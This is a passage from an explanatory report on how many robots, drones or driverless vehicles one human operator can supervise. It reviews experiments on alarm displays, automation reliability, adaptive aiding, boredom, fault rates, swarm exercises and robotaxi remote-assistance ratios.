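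The two reports differ on how the displays compared. According to the 2012 abstract, performance was equivalent with both, and more frequent alerts improved performance but raised workload. In the reanalysis, more victims appeared on camera with the open list (p = 0.024). Workload was highest with the open list at 90% reliability, lowest with the queue at 90%, and about the same with both displays at 50%. The effect of more alarms on workload therefore depended on the display, perhaps because the queue hid most of the alarms.

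Chien and colleagues consider the queue more robust because reliability made little difference to the people using it. With the open list, the effects of reliability on repairs and on the share of victims marked just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055 and p = 0.051). These results do not establish that the displays differ, which would take a direct test of whether reliability mattered more with the open list.

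The reanalysis offers another explanation for the queue's apparent robustness. Chien and colleagues fitted hidden Markov models to the operators' clicks. In such a model, a person moves between a few unseen states of mind, each of which makes certain clicks likely. The researchers estimated the states and the chances of moving between them from the order of the clicks.

With the open list, one of the four states consisted mainly of choosing robots from the list. When the list was less reliable, people turned to the cameras more, moving to the camera state about 30% of the time after returning a robot to automatic driving. That step was too rare to appear in the model for the more reliable list. With the queue, no state centred on the alarm display at either level of reliability. People mostly found robots through the cameras, so the alarms could not help or harm them much.

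The shift towards the cameras is encouraging because it shows that people adjusted to a poor alarm list within 15 minutes. But checking six camera images for faults that raise no alarm takes attention, and each added robot increases the work.

### Remedies

Telling operators about an aid's weaknesses is the easiest remedy, but it is not enough by itself. For example, knowing that some alarms are false does not help an operator judge whether a particular alarm is. Dixon and colleagues told participants which kind of error to expect. Participants whose alarm never missed a failure still watched the gauge when the alarm was silent, and those told to expect false alarms still believed a third of them.

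Displaying the software's confidence in each proposal might help. If the planner gives one route 98% confidence and another 60%, the operator can spend more time checking the second. In the example with 40 proposals, suppose the software marks ten as doubtful, including three of the four wrong ones. An operator who spends 15 seconds on each of those ten and five seconds on each of the rest needs 300 seconds instead of 600, and has a good chance of catching three errors. The benefit disappears if the software gives wrong proposals high confidence, because people then check those proposals least.

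Some evidence for graded warnings comes from research on driving. Chien and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2004) on collision warnings for distracted drivers. Compared with warnings that were either on or off, warnings that grew stronger with the danger gave drivers a larger safety margin, led to fewer inappropriate responses to nuisance alarms, and were trusted more. But an operator may have to compare several graded warnings at once, whereas a driver has one vehicle and usually one hazard at a time.

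Sound can also help people keep track of a vehicle that the automation is handling. Chien and colleagues also summarise work by Donmez and colleagues (2009), in which a continuous sound reflecting the state of a monitored task helped operators of uncrewed aircraft predict what would happen next, but could interfere with their other tasks. One such sound may be useful, but eight at once would probably be too confusing to help. A written history of recent changes avoids this problem, though Chien and colleagues warn that people reading a long list can miss current events.

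Showing the reasons for a proposal lets the operator check the premise as well as the conclusion. An operator who reads that a detour avoids "a blockage reported three hours ago" may question whether the route is still blocked, which a line on a map would not prompt. But reading reasons takes time. In the second experiment by Ruff and colleagues, participants judged each route change by applying a rule to two fuel levels and a rating of the aircraft's resources. Each judgment took 2.2 seconds longer than the visual check in the first experiment, or about 35 seconds over the 16 route changes in a mission. The researchers added the rule to make the task harder, not to test explanations, so the result indicates the extra time involved but doesn't measure any benefit of showing reasons.

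Another option is adaptive aiding, which turns the aid on only when the operator is overloaded. The aid then has fewer chances to mislead, and the operator stays in practice and knows what the robots are doing. But the aid acts when the operator has the least time to check it.

Suppose 15 of the same 40 decisions fall in busy periods. An aid that is always on makes four wrong proposals, and an operator who catches half of them lets two through. An aid that is on only in busy periods makes 1.5 wrong proposals on average, and a rushed operator who catches a quarter of them lets through about 1.1. The operator also makes the other 25 decisions alone. If they get 2% of those wrong, the total is about 1.6 errors, fewer than with the aid always on, but if they get 10% wrong, the total rises to about 3.6. Adaptive aiding therefore suits tasks that people do well when they have time.

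Experiments on adaptive aiding, in which an aid switches on and off, need to compare it with the same aid left on throughout. Comparing it only with no aid would show whether help is useful, but not whether the switching adds anything. Ruff and colleagues planned further research on levels of automation that could change during a mission or apply to particular tasks.

Designers can also change the length of the veto period. In the Ruff experiment, lengthening it from 15 to 40 seconds cut unreviewed images from 12.4% to 1%. But a longer period delays the action whenever the operator does not respond, which may be acceptable for a camera image but not for an aircraft about to enter a threat area.

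### Errors as the team grows

If each robot generates the same number of proposals, a larger team produces more wrong ones even when the software is no worse. Suppose four robots bring 40 proposals and eight bring 80. At 90% reliability, the operator faces four wrong proposals with the smaller team and eight with the larger. What matters for fan-out is whether the operator still catches the same share:

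| | Wrong actions | Wrong actions per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Four robots, operator catches three quarters | 1 | 0.25 |
| Eight robots, operator catches three quarters | 2 | 0.25 |
| Eight robots, operator catches one quarter | 6 | 0.75 |

Two operators with four robots each would let through two wrong actions in total, while one operator with all eight robots who catches only a quarter of the wrong actions would let through six. The other 74 actions are right, so the score might still look good, and an experiment that counts only completed tasks could conclude that one person can handle eight robots.

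None of the experiments in this section reports how the rate of wrong actions per robot or per hour changes with team size. Chien and colleagues always used six robots, Chen and colleagues always used four, and Dixon and colleagues used none. Ruff and colleagues compared teams of two and four aircraft, but they report times and ratings by team size, not errors per aircraft.

Their first experiment suggests, indirectly, that people catch a smaller share of the automation's errors when they supervise more aircraft. People had 34 images to check with two aircraft and 66 with four, about the same number per aircraft. The number of route changes stayed at 16, so the larger team brought no extra work of that kind, as in the RoboLeader experiment. With four aircraft, people took longer over images and route changes, aircraft spent more time in threat areas, and people trusted the system less. They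 were also less likely to respond before the automation acted (p < 0.01), and people cannot catch an error in an action they never reviewed. The effect on images must have been small, since only about 1% of them went unreviewed with time limits this long.

Earlier results on the same team sizes were less clear. *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) reports that a previous test found no significant difference between two and four aircraft except in combination with other variables. In the *FleetScape* experiment (2026), pilots with larger fleets merely reacted to problems. An operator working this way has less time to question the software's proposals and could well catch a smaller share of its errors.

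To measure this properly, researchers would have to plant a known number of wrong proposals per robot and count how many go through with, say, 4, 8 and 12 robots. This gets harder as the software improves. At 99% reliability, a session with 40 proposals will usually contain no errors, and adding errors to get more data would teach participants to be suspicious. Sessions would also have to last longer than 15 minutes, because attention tends to decline during long periods of monitoring. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied sustained attention in a simulation of several uncrewed aircraft with automated support. Ruff and colleagues expect people to leave more actions to the automation in longer missions. An operator who caught three quarters of the errors in the first 16 minutes might catch far fewer after several hours.

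## From simulator sessions to working fleets

Most of the sessions described so far lasted 8 to 30 minutes. Predator drone operators work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting, according to PsyPost's *Driving drones can be a drag* (2012), an article about research at MIT. Participants in the experiments also usually had less training than working operators, dealt with far more faults per hour and faced no consequence worse than a low score. Each of these differences could change how much an aid helps or how many robots one person can supervise.

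### Long shifts with little to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports on four-hour sessions in which the vehicles needed a person's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants supervised four simulated drones. Software scheduled the drones' work, though not always well. Participants chose areas to search, labelled targets as hostile or friendly and ordered strikes on the hostile ones.

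People spent almost half the time distracted. Video recordings showed them checking their phones, reading or getting up for snacks. They became less able to stay focused over the four hours, but their reaction times generally got shorter, which suggests that they were still getting better at the task.

Distraction harmed scores less than one might expect. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He looked back at the screen regularly, often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five top performers were distracted more than a third of the time. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently.

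That strategy works only if problems can wait. An operator who checks the screen every five minutes will take two and a half minutes on average to notice a silent fault. That delay may be acceptable for a drone searching an empty area, but not for one about to enter a hazard area.

The four-drone simulation needed a person only 5% of the time, but PsyPost reports that most people kept themselves busy for 11% of it. The required work takes up 1.25% of the operator's time per drone, which would allow 56 drones under the 70% limit on busy time. The recorded 11%, which adds only the work that people found for themselves, would allow 25, though nobody tested either number.

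Most of the aids in this report are meant for operators with too much to do. On a quiet shift, an aid that saves effort could remove some of the little work that keeps the operator alert, and adding a few robots might improve attention. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues note that little earlier work had tried to improve low-workload supervision through design. They tested sound alerts as one way to do it.

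Companies also use breaks to limit fatigue. In 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their driverless vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks. May Mobility wrote that its shifts last under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Even 75 minutes is more than twice as long as most of the experimental sessions.

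### How fault rates change the meaning of a ratio

The number of robots per operator reveals little about how hard the job is. The operator's work also depends on how often each robot needs help and how long the help takes:

minutes of work per hour = robots × requests per robot per hour × minutes per request

Here are two invented fleets, each with one operator for 40 robots:

| | Delivery robots on familiar pavements | Search robots in a damaged building |
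|---|---|---|
| Requests per robot | One every 10 hours | Two every hour |
| Time per request | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Work with 40 robots | 4 minutes per hour | 240 minutes per hour |
| Robots that keep one operator 70% busy | 420 | 7 |

The first operator has nothing to fix 93% of the time. The second job would take four people working without pause, or six if each stayed within the 70% limit.

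Faults are usually much more frequent in experiments than in working fleets, because researchers need enough of them to measure anything. In the study of unreliable alarm lists, each robot's route contained four faults per 15-minute session, so six robots could produce 96 faults an hour. If working robots each failed once every eight hours, a fleet would need 768 of them to produce as many.

When faults are rare, the operator has less work, but each fault may take longer to fix. An operator who last saw the problem a month ago has to remember the procedure and may need a moment to notice the alarm, while a participant who has just freed three stuck robots already knows what to do with the fourth. Interaction times measured with frequent faults are therefore probably too short for a fleet where faults are rare.

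Averages also don't show whether faults happen together. If a network failure stops all 40 delivery robots at once and each takes a minute to restart, the last one waits 39 minutes, even though the operator's average workload is very low. An aid that ranks the robots by urgency would help little on an ordinary day but a great deal during such a failure.

### Novices, safe robots and perfect networks

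*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, reports a study run under fairly typical laboratory conditions. Its 48 paid participants were 19 to 27 years old and trained for 20 to 30 minutes with videos and practice. The analysis covers their first 20 minutes with the simulated robots. Motional's letter, by contrast, describes about 60 days of training for the people who assist its robotaxis, including classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and supervised work.

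Trained operators should need less time with each robot, which would raise fan-out with or without an aid. They may also gain less from an aid. The best performer in the StarVis experiment, for example, hardly used the display. Professionals may be less willing to follow an aid's advice. In the replanning experiment, nobody with military experience consistently followed the software's pace. An aid that works well with students could fail with professionals because they ignore it.

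Mistakes also have more serious consequences outside the laboratory. In RESCU, losing a robot reduced the score by only one point. A person responsible for a vehicle with passengers would probably check more before acting, so each interaction would take longer.

Most simulators also respond immediately, whereas signals to and from a real vehicle take time. In their review of 35 studies, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski mention one that varied this delay, with at most two robots per person. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, puts the average one-way delay at 100 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the company. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a safe limit for remote advice.

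A delay of this size adds almost nothing to a 30-second interaction in which the operator picks a route and the robot follows it. It matters much more when the operator steers by hand, as people did to repair robots in the alarm experiments. A simulator without delay may therefore underestimate the benefit of aids that let operators give goals instead of steering commands.

Small samples can also exaggerate an aid's benefit, even for people like the participants. With five people per group, as in the StarVis experiment, the group averages have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary) to reach p < 0.05 in an ordinary t-test. If an aid's true benefit is half a standard deviation, any experiment of this size that finds a significant benefit will overstate it roughly threefold or more. Gains in a working fleet are therefore likely to be smaller than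 the published ones.

### What reviews of the research find

A meta-analysis could average out such errors by combining many experiments. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski cite one by Hocraffer and Nam (2017), but it covers only drone swarms. Their review describes its 35 studies without combining the effects statistically, so it gives no average benefit for any kind of aid.

The review shows how narrow the research is. About 63% of the studies used only ground robots, and search and rescue was the most common task. According to its list of team sizes, only three of the 35 studies gave one person more than 12 robots, and none gave more than 20. The review excludes military research, so it leaves out the missile experiment and much of the work on armed drones.

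The evidence that adding robots does harm is more consistent than the evidence that automation helps. Some studies found that larger robot teams led to more damaged robots or poorer performance, because workload rose or operators could not pay enough attention. Others found that automation reduced workload and improved performance, but two studies found that more automation did not necessarily help.

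Estimates of the best team size also differ. Crandall and Cummings found a plateau at about six robots, while two other papers proposed a fan-out of nine. Both came from the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon group and tested teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots, so no participant supervised nine. That group produced at least eight of the 35 studies, often with similar search tasks, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent laboratories.

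### One commander and 100 robots

The 100-robot field studies mentioned at the start of this report were part of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at a US Army training site built like a small town. Wheeled robots and drones searched the buildings for printed markers that stood for people, explosives and information.

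A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed the swarm from a room with no view of the robots. As in most of the laboratory experiments, the commander monitored the mission throughout and decided when to act. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that the commander could start in stages. The commander could also order a task during the mission, such as surveying a building, and let software choose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, and drones flew back by themselves when they finished. On the main test days, the swarm had more than 80 physical vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones.

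Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measures such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They counted estimates of 60 or more, on a scale up to 100, as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, reached that level. The share was 16% during the 35 minutes when the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible for visiting officials, and about 5% for the rest of that session.

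The commander's longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a windy day when the radio network kept failing. The commander was trying to get the system working with 30 simulated vehicles at the time, not directing a large swarm, so the number of robots would have predicted poorly when this person needed help.

In sessions that mixed real and simulated drones, the software sometimes assigned a real drone to a task meant for a simulated one, and a mistaken launch could have endangered the safety crew nearby. One commander reported feeling overloaded when the software's choices could not be trusted and he or she had to pick vehicles by hand for every order. This is direct evidence that real consequences can add work that a simulator leaves out. It also shows how much the commander depended on automatic assignment to direct this many robots.

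The workload figures are approximate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of another task. The noise meter often failed, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the sensor-based estimates averaged 47.

The exercise also had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Their results don't show what an ordinary operator could do after a short course. The exercise didn't compare this swarm with smaller ones, so it shows that one person could direct about 100 robots, but not that 100 achieved more than 50 would have.

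The commanders also had help from team members who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed orders to the robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET system, lists five human roles, including a swarm health engineer who monitors the network and the condition of individual robots. In most laboratory experiments, the operator has to notice faulty robots as well as direct the mission. The ratio of one commander to 100 robots does not count the people who did part of that work.

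DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground exploration, let only one person per team interact with the robots after launch. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes one team's robots, which were designed to need very little human interaction. At the first event, however, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object. The robots had not detected these errors themselves, so a system in which people only answer robots' requests would have missed them. The supervisor's workload also rose substantially as the fleet grew in size and complexity, until the team improved the interface.

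### Several people sharing a fleet

Working fleets usually have more than one operator. In an experiment by Whetten and colleagues, people searched for bombs either alone or in pairs. With six robots, a person working alone kept an average of 3.47 active, compared with 2.19 per person in a pair. People working alone found an average of 5 bombs and people in pairs found 3.56 each, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.192).

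Whetten and colleagues conclude that fan-out can fall without lowering performance. The evidence for this is weak, because only eight people worked alone in that condition and the average per person was 29% lower in pairs. There is better evidence that sharing the work freed up people's attention. In a harder version with 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42% more questions in a secondary task (p = 0.042) and reported less mental effort and time pressure.

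Spare attention is useful in a shared fleet because any free operator can take the next request. Suppose that requests arrive at random, vary in length and keep every operator busy 70% of the time. If each operator has a separate group of robots, about 70% of requests have to wait because that operator is busy. If 70 operators share all the robots, with the same number of robots per person, and any of them can answer any request, only about three requests in 1,000 have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula. The advantage of sharing shrinks if only some operators can handle certain requests, and a network failure that affects hundreds of robots at once can overwhelm even a large group.

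NASA has studied m:N control, in which m people share control of N drones. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* tests whether automation can help such a group manage its workload. Another NASA study, *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)*, examines an interface for operators responsible for 100 small drones. The interface has a live map in the centre and side panels that list the aircraft, their tasks and any alerts, so operators have to monitor continuously and also respond to alerts.

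Some of this research also uses more experienced people than most laboratory studies do. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures of Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, ten people with expertise in operating drones performed a simulated delivery task. The study examines how workload, trust and self-confidence affect how operators allocate tasks. Sharing aircraft between operators also creates coordination work, which *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) studies in a desktop simulation.

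Other recent work suggests that the number of drones may not be the main source of workload. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) modelled one pilot supervising a large fleet of delivery drones over a city. Adding aircraft had only a small effect on workload, and other visual and mental demands mattered more. Commercial UAV News reports a similar finding, presented to a NASA-sponsored working group in 2025, that communication requirements affected workload more than the number of drones.

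These findings are plausible for drones that rarely need help, since an extra drone then adds little work, but they do not show that one person can supervise an unlimited number. The first finding is also a model's prediction, and real flights have not yet matched the simulations. Aerospace America describes tests at NASA's Langley Research Center in which five drones flew at once, but each human supervisor monitored only one. The researchers tested supervision of several aircraft per person only in simulation.

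### Driverless vehicles that ask for help

Robotaxi companies already have many more vehicles than remote operators. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The agents do not watch the vehicles continuously. A vehicle sends a question when it meets an ambiguous situation, and it can reject the agent's advice.

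Not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once, so each agent supports fewer than 43 moving vehicles on average. Waymo's vehicles drive about four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. If they average 15 miles an hour, there are about 23 moving vehicles per agent.

Waymo's software assigns each request to an available agent with the right certification. According to Waymo's letter, an interaction typically lasts seconds, after which the agent returns to the shared pool. The letter also says that the vehicle resolves most of its questions before an agent answers. Tesla's letter describes a similar queue, in which operators can connect only to vehicles that the software assigns to them. As a last resort, they can also drive a vehicle directly at up to 10 miles an hour.

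These are forced queues, but the alarm experiments are a poor guide to how well they work, because at a robotaxi company another agent can take a second request if the first agent is busy, and requests don't interrupt a search for victims.

Motional's letter describes something closer to management by consent. The vehicle stops, reports the situation and proposes a plan, which the agent can approve or replace. The vehicle will not carry out an approved plan if it detects a danger. Aurora's specialists also respond only when a truck requests help, and they cannot drive it.

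The companies claim that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts this because a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the incident. The senator's report does not establish why the agent was wrong, but an agent who joins only when a vehicle requests help has just seconds to understand the situation. In this case the automation accepted a person's mistake, the reverse of automation bias.

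All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often people help their vehicles. Waymo's ratio rules out a remote driver for every car, but it is weaker evidence for the website Human Progress's claim that the vehicles handle the vast majority of situations alone, because it only loosely limits how often they ask for help. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 for each hour an agent is on duty. If a request takes 30 seconds, an agent who is busy 70% of the time can answer 84 requests an hour, or about 2.5 per ride. The published figures are therefore compatible with anything from almost no requests to more than two per ride.

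Rules on how many vehicles one person may supervise vary, and they may reflect more than how many a person can handle. US rules for small drones normally allow one aircraft per pilot, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance to driverless vehicles. According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because of fears that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, and has since relaxed the rule.

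### Which findings are likely to transfer

Supervising too many robots affected trained people in much the same way as students. Awareness or performance suffered among Navy personnel with 16 missiles, professional pilots with more than about ten drones, and RESCU's novices with eight robots. Operators of working fleets are therefore likely to show the same decline once they are busy enough, but probably at different numbers of robots, because missiles, inspection drones and search robots need help at different rates and for different lengths of time.

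Operators of working fleets are also likely to make the same mistakes as operators in the experiments if their displays share the same features. Highlighted conflicts and warning lists both led to fixation, although the two displays had little in common except that they drew attention to some problems and away from the rest. Training may make this mistake less common.

An aid's benefit will transfer only if the fleet has the problem the aid solves. An open alarm list, for example, would add little for a robotaxi that already sends a help request when it gets stuck. Robotaxis may still make errors they do not detect, like the wrong reports in the Subterranean Challenge, and an agent who waits for requests will miss these errors. Most of the experiments in this report tested people who watched their robots continuously, so they offer little evidence about how often such errors would go unnoticed.

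Even a ratio measured at the same company can soon be out of date. Motional states in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, because its vehicles have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. An aid designed in 2022 to help agents plan routes around obstacles would now help with only a small share of requests.
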